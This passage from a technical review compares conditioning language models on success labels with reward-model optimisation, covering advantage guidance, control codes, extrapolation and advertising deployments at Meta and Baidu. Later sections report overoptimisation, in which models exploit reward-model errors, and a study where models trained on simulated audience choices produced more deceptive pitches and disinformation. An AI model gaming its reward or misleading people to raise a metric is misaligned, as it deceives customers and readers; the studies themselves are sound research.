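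The program compares the advantage with a threshold for the task and inserts the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before the action. It always marks corrections by human operators as positive. The model trains on all the data, good and bad, and is given the positive label when it runs. A guidance weight could strengthen the label's effect, but Amin and colleagues preferred to adjust the threshold because large weights can push the robot toward extreme movements.

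On the two hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, learning from the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The researchers also trained models on the same data with advantage-weighted regression and with PPO. On a task with T-shirts and shorts, conditioning on the label produced far more successes per hour than either method. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where it had often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

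These results show that conditioning on a binary label can work well outside simulated games. It is less certain how much of the success comes from using the advantage, because the main experiments don't include a robot conditioned on the raw outcome of each attempt. Whether a shirt gets folded also depends much more on the robot's actions than a post's popularity depends on its wording.

Part of the idea carries over to text. A developer could compare each post's likes with the usual number for that account. In the example with large and small accounts, half of the posts of each kind would beat their own account's median, and formal writing would make up 50% of those posts, as it should. But the comparison needs the actual counts. If the records show only whether a post scored high, every high-scoring post beats its account's average of 80% or 20%, so the new label is identical to the old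 one. The robot's other advantage is harder to copy. A camera can show progress partway through a task, such as a half-folded shirt, but readers respond only to finished posts.

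## Ignored labels and requests beyond the data

A label unaffected by luck or confounding can still fail to steer the model. The simplest check is to request several values and compare each with the result. Suppose a publisher asks for headlines with click rates of 1%, 2% and 10%. If all three requests produce the same kind of headline, the model is ignoring the label. If the request for 2% produces headlines that earn 2%, the model has followed the label, even though the publisher would have preferred 3%. If no headline in the training data came near 10%, the model has no examples of what that request means.

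### Requests that make no difference

Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, ran this check on agents that condition on advantage. They used 20 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes, handles several objects or solves a puzzle. Each task has a million recorded steps of scripted behaviour with random goals. One network estimates the advantage of each recorded action, and a second network, the policy, learns to reproduce the action from the situation and that estimate. The policy turns random noise into a movement in ten small steps, so the same request can lead to different actions.

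The advantage the agent achieved barely depended on the advantage requested. On the hardest tasks, it often took equally good actions whatever the request, and it often fell short when asked for a high advantage. Changing the request had practically no effect on how often it completed the tasks.

To find out why, Zhou and Levine computed the gradient, the direction in which a training step changes the network's weights, once with the true advantages and once with random ones. The two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1, so whether the labels were right hardly affected training. They also found that raising the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile for the situation moved the action less than half as far, in average squared distance, as drawing new starting noise did.

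A weak response to a label isn't always a fault. In the earlier example with texts A and B, a model that had learned a weak label perfectly changed its writing only slightly. Russo likewise says that correctly aimed conditioning on success fails by being too cautious when actions have little influence on the outcome. But the label in these tasks was strong, because the program computes it from the situation and the action.

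Zhou and Levine trace the problem partly to the records, which usually contain only one action for each situation. The policy has no examples of better or worse actions in the same situation, so it can lower its loss by learning the usual action and ignoring the label. A transformer with more than twice as many parameters didn't solve this. Its actions varied more with the request, but its gradients were still insensitive to the labels and its success rate was slightly lower.

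The decision transformer, which conditions on returns, has a similar weakness. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) says the match between requested and achieved returns is often overlooked, and adds a training objective to make higher requests lead to higher returns.

### Matching a value or maximising it

Even a policy that follows its label faithfully may not do what the user wants. Suppose that the label y is the action's advantage A plus a random error with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on y gives an action a in situation s a probability proportional to

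p(a | s) × exp[−(y − A)² / 2σ²].

The second factor is largest when A equals y and falls off equally on both sides, so an action that exceeds the request by one point loses as much probability as one that falls short by one point. Classifier-free guidance doesn't help, because a guidance weight w multiplies the exponent and holds the policy more strictly to y.

Zhou and Levine's alternative, contrastive guidance, uses a high request y₊ and a low request y₋ together:

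log p(a | s) + w × [log p(a | s, y₊) − log p(a | s, y₋)].

The subtraction cancels the terms with A², which leaves a probability proportional to

p(a | s) × exp[w × (y₊ − y₋) × A / σ²].

This factor keeps growing as A grows, so a better action always gains more than a worse one. The table shows a case with three equally common actions and σ = 1. The last column uses requests of 1 and −1 with a weight of 1.

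| Advantage of the action | Ordinary probability | Asking for 1 | Asking for 1 with a guidance weight of 4 | Contrastive guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

Requesting an advantage of 1 produces an average advantage of exactly 1, with or without guidance. Contrastive guidance produces an average of 1.85, although neither of its requests is above 1. DExperts applies the same formula to text, replacing the high request with the expert and the low request with the anti-expert.

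Labels with only two values avoid the problem. The robot model π*0.6 conditions on "Advantage: positive", which has no upper limit for an action to exceed. Exact numbers and ranges with an upper limit do have the problem. For example, the YouTube prompts of Khandelwal and colleagues include the number of views. If a model that had learned those prompts perfectly were asked for 10,000 views, it would write what videos with about 10,000 views contain, even if it could imitate videos with a million.

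### Making the policy respond

Contrastive guidance is useless if the high and low requests produce the same actions. Zhou and Levine therefore changed the training in three ways:

1. **Separate networks.** One network learns the usual action without any label. Another learns only the correction that the label calls for, so it can't lower its loss by relearning the usual action.
2. **Imagined actions.** For each recorded situation, the program draws seven more actions from the first network and estimates the advantage of each. The second network trains on all eight.
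3. **Scaling by situation.** The program rescales the eight advantages to a common average and spread. A label of 1 then means one standard deviation better than the alternatives in that situation.

With these changes, the request affected the actions more than the starting noise did, and the achieved advantages came close to the requested ones. Separate networks and imagined actions each helped, and using both worked best. Three imagined actions gave worse results than seven, but more than seven added little.

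The full method, Advantage Guidance, combines this training with contrastive guidance. Zhou and Levine tested it on the 20 tasks and on six others whose data came mostly from successful demonstrations. The table gives average success rates. "Plain conditioning" is the agent that ignored its label, and the next column shows the best result among eight earlier methods for each row.

| Tasks | Plain conditioning | Best earlier method | Advantage Guidance |
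|---|---|---|---|
| One cube (5 tasks) | 91.8% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Two cubes (5) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Scene with several objects (5) | 91.5% | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Puzzle (5) | 2.9% | 63.8% | 79.3% |
| One block, demonstrations (1) | 73.5% | 81.8% | 95.9% |
| Two blocks, demonstrations (2) | 61.8% | 84.0% | 91.4% |
| Chamber, demonstrations (3) | 46.3% | 61.8% | 73.3% |

Advantage Guidance has an average success rate of 71% across all 26 tasks, compared with 49% for plain conditioning and 62% for the best single competing method. It had the highest or joint highest rate on 17 tasks. On one of the scene tasks, however, it succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 80% for plain conditioning. Plain conditioning probably did well on the cube and scene tasks through imitation, since changing its request made no difference.

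A design that needs less computation trains the policy in the new way and then requests a high advantage. This did about as well as contrastive guidance on the 20 original tasks, but clearly worse on the six with demonstrations. Experts' actions cover a narrow range, and success fell sharply when the requested advantage was too high, probably because the data contained nothing like it. Another simple method draws many actions from an ordinary imitator and takes the one with the highest estimated value. With enough draws, this slightly beat Advantage Guidance on the original tasks, but not on those with demonstrations. It also needed much more computation for every action.

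All of these are control tasks with continuous movements, and the study did not test text. Language models don't share the problem to the same degree, since the work on toxicity showed that they can follow labels a program computes from the text. The matching problem still applies to text, because it follows from Bayes' rule for any kind of output. The shortage of alternatives may also apply, because an article normally has one headline, just as a recorded situation has one action.

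### Control codes that agree with the context

In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) studied a case in which each context comes with only one text. They trained BART, a small language model that turns one text into another, to write headlines for news articles. A control code in front of each article requests a short headline (for phones) or a long one (for desktop screens), with the boundary at 55 characters. In training, the code always matches the headline's length.

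The article also helps predict headline length. Given only the article, a classifier guessed "short" or "long" correctly 73% of the time, against a base rate of 64%. Longer articles tend to have longer headlines. Words such as "petfinder" and "saildrone" are associated with short headlines, and the names of some large news outlets with long ones. In most training examples the article and the code indicate the same length, so the model can rely partly on the article, and this seldom makes its predictions worse.

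The model produced a headline of the requested length 89.6% of the time when Chai and colleagues requested the real headline's length, but only 64.1% of the time when they requested the other length. They found the same pattern when the model wrote sentences for meta-reviews, which summarise the reviews of a scientific paper, using codes for nine types of sentence, and when it wrote search advertisements using codes for nine advertising strategies.

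| Model and request | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Search ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary codes, same type as the real text | 89.6% | 90% | 76% |
| Ordinary codes, any other type | 64.1% | 75% | 65% |
| Ordinary codes, main test | 78.0% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Resampled data, main test | 79.0% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
| FAST, main test | 82.5% | 87.1% | 80.5% |

The main test for headlines used articles for which students had written both short and long versions.

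One remedy is to resample the training data using propensity scores, which CaM-Gen used to estimate the effects of text features. Here the score is the probability of a text's type given its context, and the program weights each example by one divided by its score when sampling. After resampling, the context barely helps predict the code, but rare examples are repeated many times. The effect on control was small and inconsistent, and word overlap with the reference texts fell slightly.

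FAST, short for feedback aware self-training, creates the missing examples instead:

1. Train a model with control codes in the usual way.
2. For every context, have it write a text for each code that the real text doesn't have.
3. Check each new text with a classifier (or by counting characters) and discard those of the wrong type.
4. Add the rest to the data and train again.

Step 3 removed 25% to 40% of the new texts. Without this check, accuracy fell by 7 to 12 points, and on headlines it was lower than with ordinary codes. With a much weaker classifier, accuracy was still 86.1% on meta-reviews and 76.6% on advertisements, so the check doesn't have to be very accurate.

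One article explained why an earthquake app in Los Angeles had sent no alert. Asked for a short headline, the ordinary model wrote "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail to warn of earthquakes?" (62 characters). FAST wrote "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail? Not quite" (49 characters), which includes the answer. When professional judges sorted the generated advertisements by strategy, they matched the code for 58.4% of FAST's texts and 52.1% of the ordinary model's. The gain was larger with the automatic classifier (80.5% against 68.1%), but that classifier had also filtered FAST's training data.

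The method assumes that every control code makes sense for every context, but some don't. A model asked for a sentence about the authors' rebuttal may invent a rebuttal if there was none.

An engagement label is likely to have the same defect when the model also receives the subject, as in CaM-Gen. A publisher needs such a label most when the subject is dull, but the records lack dull subjects with a "high" label. FAST's remedy is harder to apply here because no reader has clicked on the new headlines. A trained click predictor could replace the check in step 3, but its errors would then enter the training data. Randomised headline tests are a better source because they already contain several headlines for the same article, with different results.

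Larger models that follow plain instructions have a related weakness. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to change a text's reading difficulty, formality, length or variety of vocabulary. They scored each property from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the requested and achieved values. When asked to make a text harder to read, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when the request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. Choosing all the values at random gave an error of 0.770 over the whole test. Part of the model's error comes from the vague words "slightly" and "much" in the instructions.

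The models could often produce suitable texts when given several attempts. Taking the best of four attempts lowered the median error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.404 over the whole test, compared with 0.429 for GPT-4.1 with one attempt. Each further doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031.

### Asking for a value outside the training range

In *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*, Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) trained small language models on sentences of up to 20 tokens, each labeled with its length, and then asked for 21 to 30 tokens. They compared four ways of giving the model the length, in a transformer and in an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. The table shows how often the output had exactly the requested length.

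| Form of the number | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| A separate learned vector for each length | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Values of sine waves, as transformers use for word positions | 8.9% | 13.3% |
| The number itself | 93.3% | 62.2% |
| The number repeated to fill a vector | 100.0% | 7.8% |

Control tokens belong in the first row. Each token has its own vector, and the vector for a length of 25 keeps its random starting values if no training text has that length. The same is true of a reward token for a band of scores with no examples. A plain number lies on the same scale as the numbers in the training data, so the network can at least extrapolate from them.

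The LSTM's perfect score also depended on information that isn't available for most targets. At every step the model received both the current length and the requested one, so it only had to learn to stop when the two matched. The text could still be odd. When asked for 13 tokens, a model trained on sentences of up to 10 produced "a boy sleeping in his driveway going to arrive on the beach."

Sentiment has no such counter. After training on reviews with two to five stars, the models that received the repeated number produced one-star reviews on request 35% (LSTM) and 36% (transformer) of the time. Within the training range they hit the requested rating 46% and 48% of the time, so the loss was moderate. With learned vectors, one-star requests succeeded only 1% and 4% of the time. When models were trained on one to three stars and asked for more, no version succeeded more than 20% of the time.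 These figures are rough because the classifier that judged the reviews was right only about 65% of the time.

Another approach gives the model a direction of change instead of a target value. In *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*, Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained an editor model to make a text slightly more positive or negative. To create training pairs, their program blanks out words in a review, fills the gaps with another model, and scores both versions with a predictor trained only on reviews of two to four stars. It keeps pairs that differ by less than 0.4 stars. The editor learns to turn one version into the other, with a control token for "increase" or "decrease". To produce a very positive review, the program applies the editor ten times. In the stronger version of the method, the editor proposes five edits each time and the predictor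 picks the best.

| Method | Success within the training range | Success beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Model conditioned on the target score | 77.3% | 21.5% |
| PPLM, steered by the predictor | 52.2% | 7.7% |
| Random edits, with the predictor picking the best | 66.3% | 32.4% |
| Repeated small edits | 94.7% | 37.6% |
| Repeated small edits, with the predictor picking the best | 92.1% | 61.0% |

"Beyond" here means above 4.5 stars or below 1.5, as scored by a separate model trained on the full range. The comparison puts the score-conditioned model at a disadvantage, because it learned from the same pairs of nearly identical reviews but had to make a large change in a single step. Still, unlike a request for 5, a request for "more" always stays within the training data, since every pair is an example of "more". Contrastive guidance relies on the same idea, using the difference between two requests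 seen in training.

Proteins are a stricter test of extrapolation than sentiment, because the underlying models had already been trained on a great deal of general text, which surely included extremely negative and positive reviews. In one task, Padmakumar and colleagues trained on variants of a human protein with stability scores of −4 and above, where lower means more stable, and asked for lower scores. Repeated edits with a predictor got below −5 in 36.1% of cases, compared with 22.0% for random edits with the same predictor. The repeated edits got below −7 in only 1.9% of cases. Padmakumar and colleagues did not run the score-conditioned model or PPLM on proteins, and their final stability scores came from a simulation program rather than from measurements of real proteins.

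In a second task, with a virus protein used in gene therapy, all the training examples were worse than the natural protein. The editor produced a protein better than the natural one in 22.3% of cases with the predictor and 18.8% without it. The predictor helped little because the search started at the edge of the range covered by its training data. Its scores correlated with measured quality at 0.82 on the training examples but only 0.34 on better ones.

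*Learning Extrapolative Sequence Transformations from Markov Chains* (Hager, Khan and colleagues, 2025) improved on these results with a longer search. The search makes hundreds of random edits to a review and usually keeps those that improve the predictor's score. A model is then trained to go directly from the first version to the best one. The model reached the extreme ratings in 73.4% of cases in a single step, compared with 80.9% for the search, which took about 500 steps, and 23.7% for FUDGE. On the stability task, a version that learned from three selected steps got below −5 in 74.8% of cases and below −7 in 46.4%, although the search that supplied its training examples did so in only 27.0% and 0.5%. Hager and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier method's published results with its released code, and its developers told them that the results vary a lot, so the size of the improvement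 is uncertain.

A program can also check the results of a request instead of relying on the label. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) tests this on simulated hopping and walking robots, after removing the best runs from the data. The decision transformer often missed the requested return where examples were scarce. The paper's method generates several candidate actions and uses a verifier to choose the one that best fits the request. When the requested return is higher than any left in the data, it tends to choose the candidate with the highest estimated value.

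Randomised headline tests could supply the pairs that an editor needs, with the losing headline as the input and the winner for the same article as the output. But after several rounds of edits, the headlines could be unlike any in the tests. A click predictor trained on those tests might then be as unreliable as the protein predictor was beyond its range, and the publisher would have to run new tests to find out whether the edits had helped.

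## Optimising for the metric instead of conditioning on it

A publisher with a click predictor can use it as a reward model instead of turning its predictions into labels. A reward model scores texts by their predicted performance on the target, and the developer trains the language model to produce texts that score highly. Most reinforcement learning for chatbots works this way, with people's preferences as the target. Using this method for clicks avoids one weakness of control tokens, because the language model is no longer trained to reproduce the usual mix of successful texts. However, the results depend much more on the reward model being right.

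### The objective and its solution

In each round of training, the language model writes some texts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes the higher-scoring texts more likely and the others less likely. Without a constraint, the optimal model under this objective always writes the single highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this is true even with a perfect reward model, because any probability left on a lower-scoring text reduces the average score.

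Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If r(x) is the reward for a text x, p₀ is the starting distribution and p is the new one, training tries to maximise

(the average of r(x) over texts drawn from p) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀).

The number β sets the price of moving away. The best possible solution is

p*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which rewrites the objective as

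β × log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*).

The first term is the same for every p. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when p equals p*.

With a large β, exp(r(x)/β) is close to 1 for every text and the model hardly changes. If two headlines start out equally likely and one has a reward one point higher, the higher-reward one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1.

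### Conditioning as a special case

Now let the reward be log p(high | x), the logarithm of the chance that the text earns the label "high". Then exp(r(x)/β) is p(high | x) raised to the power 1/β. If β is 1, the solution becomes

p*(x) = p₀(x) × p(high | x) / p(high),

which is the rearranged Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues derive the same link from the other direction, by treating a text's success as an event with probability exp(r(x)). For other values of β, the power 1/β is the guidance weight from classifier guidance, so a β of 0.2 corresponds to a weight of 5.

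Conditioning and optimisation can therefore tilt the same distribution in the same direction. The table applies this to the earlier model, which writes types A and B equally often. Type A does well 60% of the time and type B 40%.

| β | Equivalent guidance weight | Share of type A | Success rate | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain conditioning) | 1 | 60% | 52.0% | 0.02 |
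| 0.5 | 2 | 69% | 53.8% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 88% | 57.7% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 98% | 59.7% | 0.61 |

At first, doubling the gain requires about four times as much divergence. Korbak and colleagues mention a similar pattern in training on human feedback, where the average reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

A model with control tokens learns from existing texts, while an optimised model learns from its own output. That output can contain wording that nobody has used, which the reward model has to score without any record of how readers responded. Quark combines the two methods by putting reward tokens on the model's own output.

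Ordinary training on existing texts minimises KL(target ‖ model), while reward training with a penalty minimises KL(model ‖ target), so they go wrong in different ways when training is imperfect. Suppose the target contains two styles in equal measure and a model has learned only one. The first divergence is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to half of the target, while the second is only 0.69. Leaving out part of the target therefore increases the loss much less in reward training.

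*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) compared conditioning on a target with optimising for it, using GPT-2 and 17 yes-or-no targets, such as containing the word "Paris" or counting as clickbait according to a classifier. One method trained the model to match the exact conditional distribution, which is GPT-2's own distribution restricted to texts that pass the test. Others maximised the pass rate, with or without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model soon wrote phrases like "high quality performance high quality performance product". With the penalty, the pass rate was slightly higher than for the matching method, but the texts were less varied. When the target was "very positive", one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism made up 4,418 of 10,000 outputs.

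In theory, the penalty should have prevented this. Every passing text has the same reward, so the ideal solution multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and preserves their relative frequencies. GPT-2 does not normally include thanks to the reader in half of its texts, so the repetition must come from imperfect training, not the objective. The matching method's texts stayed varied, but some still failed the test when training stopped.

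### AdLlama

The largest test with real readers took place on Facebook. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on click data. AdLlama powers a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions of an advertisement.

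The click data came from an older tool, in which advertisers typed several versions of a text themselves. The versions shared the same picture, title and targeting. The team kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had at least 2,000 views each, and built about 7 million pairs in which one text had a higher click-through rate than the other. The reward model learned to give each text y a score r(y) such that

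p(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))].

A text with a 60% chance of beating another therefore scores 0.41 higher. With β = 1, optimisation would multiply its probability relative to the other text by 1.5, and with β = 0.1 by about 58.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, which is what a writer needs it to do. A likely reason is that most of the variation in click rates has nothing to do with wording. Suppose two texts for a restaurant earned 5.0% and 4.6%, and two for an estate agent earned 1.2% and 1.0%. A model that predicts 4.8% for both restaurant texts and 1.1% for both estate agent texts makes small errors but doesn't show which text in each pair is better. Comparing two texts for the same advertisement cancels out the factors they share.

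The pairs may still be somewhat confounded, because the older tool automatically favoured versions that did well, and two versions may not have reached the same kinds of people.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time. This is far below the 86.5% that Jung and An reached on headlines, but they had selected pairs with clear differences. Chance also limits how accurate any model can be here. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the worse one will have the higher recorded rate about 36% of the time.

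The writer started as a version of Llama 2 that had learned to imitate a curated set of advertisements. PPO then trained it to maximise

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y),

where x is the prompt, y is the new text, and KL again measures the distance from the starting model. Jiang and colleagues added the last term because the model tended to write longer and longer texts. By the formula for p*, it multiplies a text's target probability by exp(−α/β) for every token.

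PPO reliably raised the reward, but after enough steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive. The team attributes this to overoptimisation, in which the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. They chose among saved versions of the model using a small set of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data.

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or the imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 6.7% estimate adjusts for past click rates, budget, industry and other differences, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%. A simple comparison of total clicks and views gives a larger difference, with rates of 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama. The direction of the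 effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size remains uncertain.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), though no more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations could also have raised the click rate even if the average text was no better, because Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best and had more to choose from. The trial therefore shows that the tool as a whole worked better with AdLlama.

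The comparison between AdLlama and the imitation model doesn't show that optimising for click rate works better than conditioning on a click-rate token. The imitation model was trained on rewritten advertisements, some by a larger language model and some by contractors, who followed instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten", and not on click data. AdLlama therefore differed from it in both training data and training method, and either could explain the gain. To separate the two, Meta would have needed to give a third group of advertisers a model trained on the same click data with control tokens.

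### Closer comparisons of imitation and optimisation

Some advertising systems use click-rate tokens. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) describes a method that sorts advertisements into bands by click rate and uses the bands as control codes. In *COBART*, Kanungo, Das and colleagues at Amazon used prefix tokens to write headlines with high click rates and a chosen length. But *DeepGen* (2022) reports that one version of this system combined the tokens with reinforcement learning. That version's estimated click rate was 5.82% higher than that of the group's earlier system, which used reinforcement learning without the tokens. The earlier system was also built on a different language model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tokens.

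*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used live traffic at the Chinese search company Baidu to compare three systems for writing search advertisements. An older model had been trained on past advertisements with high click rates. A newer one, based on Qwen3-8B, imitated a curated set that also included advertisements with many clicks. The third, also called RELATE, started from the same Qwen model and used reinforcement learning with a predictor of conversions, which are actions such as purchases. The measure was the rate at which people clicked and then converted.

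| System | Conversion rate relative to the older model | Texts that passed the compliance check |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, trained on high-click advertisements | – | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, imitating selected advertisements | +5.25% | 82.7% |
| RELATE, optimised for several rewards | +9.19% | 94.0% |

RELATE's conversion rate was about 3.7% higher than that of the Qwen model trained to imitate successful texts. Training only on successful texts approximates conditioning on "high", so this is some evidence that optimisation can do better than plain conditioning. But the imitation was based partly on clicks, while RELATE was optimised for conversions, and its rewards also covered relevance, factual accuracy and variety. A control token for conversions might have closed some of the gap.

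### When the score rises and the text gets worse

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of RELATE with fewer rewards, and the results show what happened when the predictor had more influence. All scores are from the same point in training. Higher is better in every column, and the last column combines relevance, correctness and compliance.

| Rewards | Predicted conversion rate | Variety | Semantic quality |
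|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Length, format and conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| All rewards (RELATE) | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, but variety fell by more than half and semantic quality by a quarter. The full system restored variety and quality but kept less than a quarter of the predicted increase. Some of the lost increase may never have been real, because the writer could have been exploiting the predictor's errors. Readers saw only text from the full system.

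*Interactor* (2026), another system for search advertisements, likewise combines a click predictor with checks by a language model, including one for whether the text is consistent with the page it links to. Rewards have the practical advantage that a developer who can measure an unwanted side effect can subtract it from the score.

A later study at Meta, *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026), measured overoptimisation more directly. The researchers left the language model's weights unchanged and used a reward model to guide its drafts. The language model wrote five versions of a human text, the reward model ranked them, and the language model analysed the ranking and wrote five more. To find out how many rounds were useful, the researchers scored the results with a second reward model trained on separate experiments.

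| Rounds of revision | Gain according to the guiding model | Gain according to the independent model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The independent model's scores for the texts rose after one round, but the second and third rounds undid more than half of the gain. The guiding model's scores showed no harm from the second round, so a developer with only that model would have had no reason to stop after the first.

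The researchers then tested 50 versions of a promotional email on 5.1 million recipients. People wrote 10 of them, and the guided process produced 40. The version the reward model scored highest finished 43rd. The best AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, but this compares the best of 40 texts with the best of 10. The trial also included no AI texts written without the reward model, so it can't show how much the guidance contributed.

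Lee and colleagues argue that a reward model this unreliable can still narrow the candidates for a live test. Its top 30 included five of the six versions that beat the best human text. That is weak evidence, since 30 versions picked at random would include at least five of the six about 22% of the time. The live test mattered more, because without it Meta might have sent the version that came 43rd.

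### Deception in simulated markets

The side effects described so far are dull or broken text, which a developer can notice by reading it. A model could also learn to mislead people because doing so raises the metric. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) looked for this in three simulated markets: sales pitches for electronics, candidates' campaign statements, and social media posts about news articles.

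The experiments used two open models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who commented on both messages and chose one. The model then trained on the message most of them chose. In a second version, called text feedback, it also learned to predict their comments. Each market had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o checked the finished messages for harmful content, such as claims the source didn't support.

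The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. "Sales" refers to how often the audience chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's, not to actual purchases, so 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of the time instead of half. The 6.3% and 14.0% figures come from different versions of the training. Llama gained 6.3 points with 5.7% more deception in the simpler version, and 5.9 points with 14.0% more deception in the version with text feedback. The table uses text feedback throughout.

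| Market and model | Wins against the untrained model | Harmful behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
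| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Some of the percentage increases reflect very few messages. Llama's 14.0% increase is about three extra misleading pitches among 1,024. The 188.6% increase, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to dismiss. The paper's margins of error cover only repeated runs of the checker, not the chance involved in which products and articles the test included.

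The link between success and deception also varied. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, whereas Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more often. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric increased again, but election disinformation didn't change on average.

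In one test, real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. But neither audience could easily penalise a false claim. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not specify the material. The simulated customers chose between pitches without seeing the product description. A real buyer might return the case and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that people with outside knowledge may penalise invented claims.

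El and Zou used no reward model and no KL penalty. Their simpler method trains on the winner of each pair, which approximates conditioning on the label "won", as a control token does. Exact conditioning on a label that covers half of the texts can at most double how often any feature appears, so it could have raised Qwen's 17 misleading posts to no more than about 34. The simpler method produced about 41, and text feedback produced about 49. The excess could be chance, since the counts are small, or the models may have learned a broader habit from the winners, such as adding specific details whether or not the source contains them.

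### Whether weak conditioning is safer

The case for conditioning rests on this limit to how much a label can raise the frequency of any text. Optimisation has no such limit as β shrinks. Suppose that one text in 10,000 contains an invented fact, and that the reward model gives such texts a 0.9 chance of being labelled "high" and all others a 0.5 chance. Conditioning on "high" raises the share of texts with invented facts to 1.8 in 10,000. Optimising with the logarithm of that chance as the reward raises it to 3.4% when β is 0.1, and to 93% when β is 0.05. These shares are the same whether readers really like the inventions or the reward model is mistaken.

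A conditional model is also trained on examples of nearly everything it writes. The failures at Meta and Baidu occurred when a model was optimised to write texts that its reward model scored highly, and more optimisation did more damage. A control token that barely changes the output can't do much of this damage.

The counterargument is that the limit depends on how strongly the model is tilted toward the metric, not on the method. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty makes only a modest update. A developer who finds a click token too weak will probably raise the guidance weight, and in the example above a weight of 20 also produces 93%. If plain conditioning is safer mainly because it has little effect, it loses that advantage once a developer makes it strong enough to be useful.

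Staying close to existing text also protects poorly against rare harms, because the KL divergence averages over everything a model writes. If we measure only whether a post contains disinformation, the rise from 1.66% to 4.79% gives a divergence of 0.02, the same as for plain conditioning in the table of types A and B. A penalty on the divergence would barely reflect this rise. Existing text may also be dishonest. If misleading headlines are more common among the successful ones, a token for success will make the model write more of them, and confounding can add features that didn't cause the success.

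Rewards can explicitly penalise such features. RELATE's did, and its texts passed the compliance check more often than those of the models trained by imitation. Control tokens can do something similar if the training data have a second label for accuracy, but this requires enough texts that are both accurate and successful.

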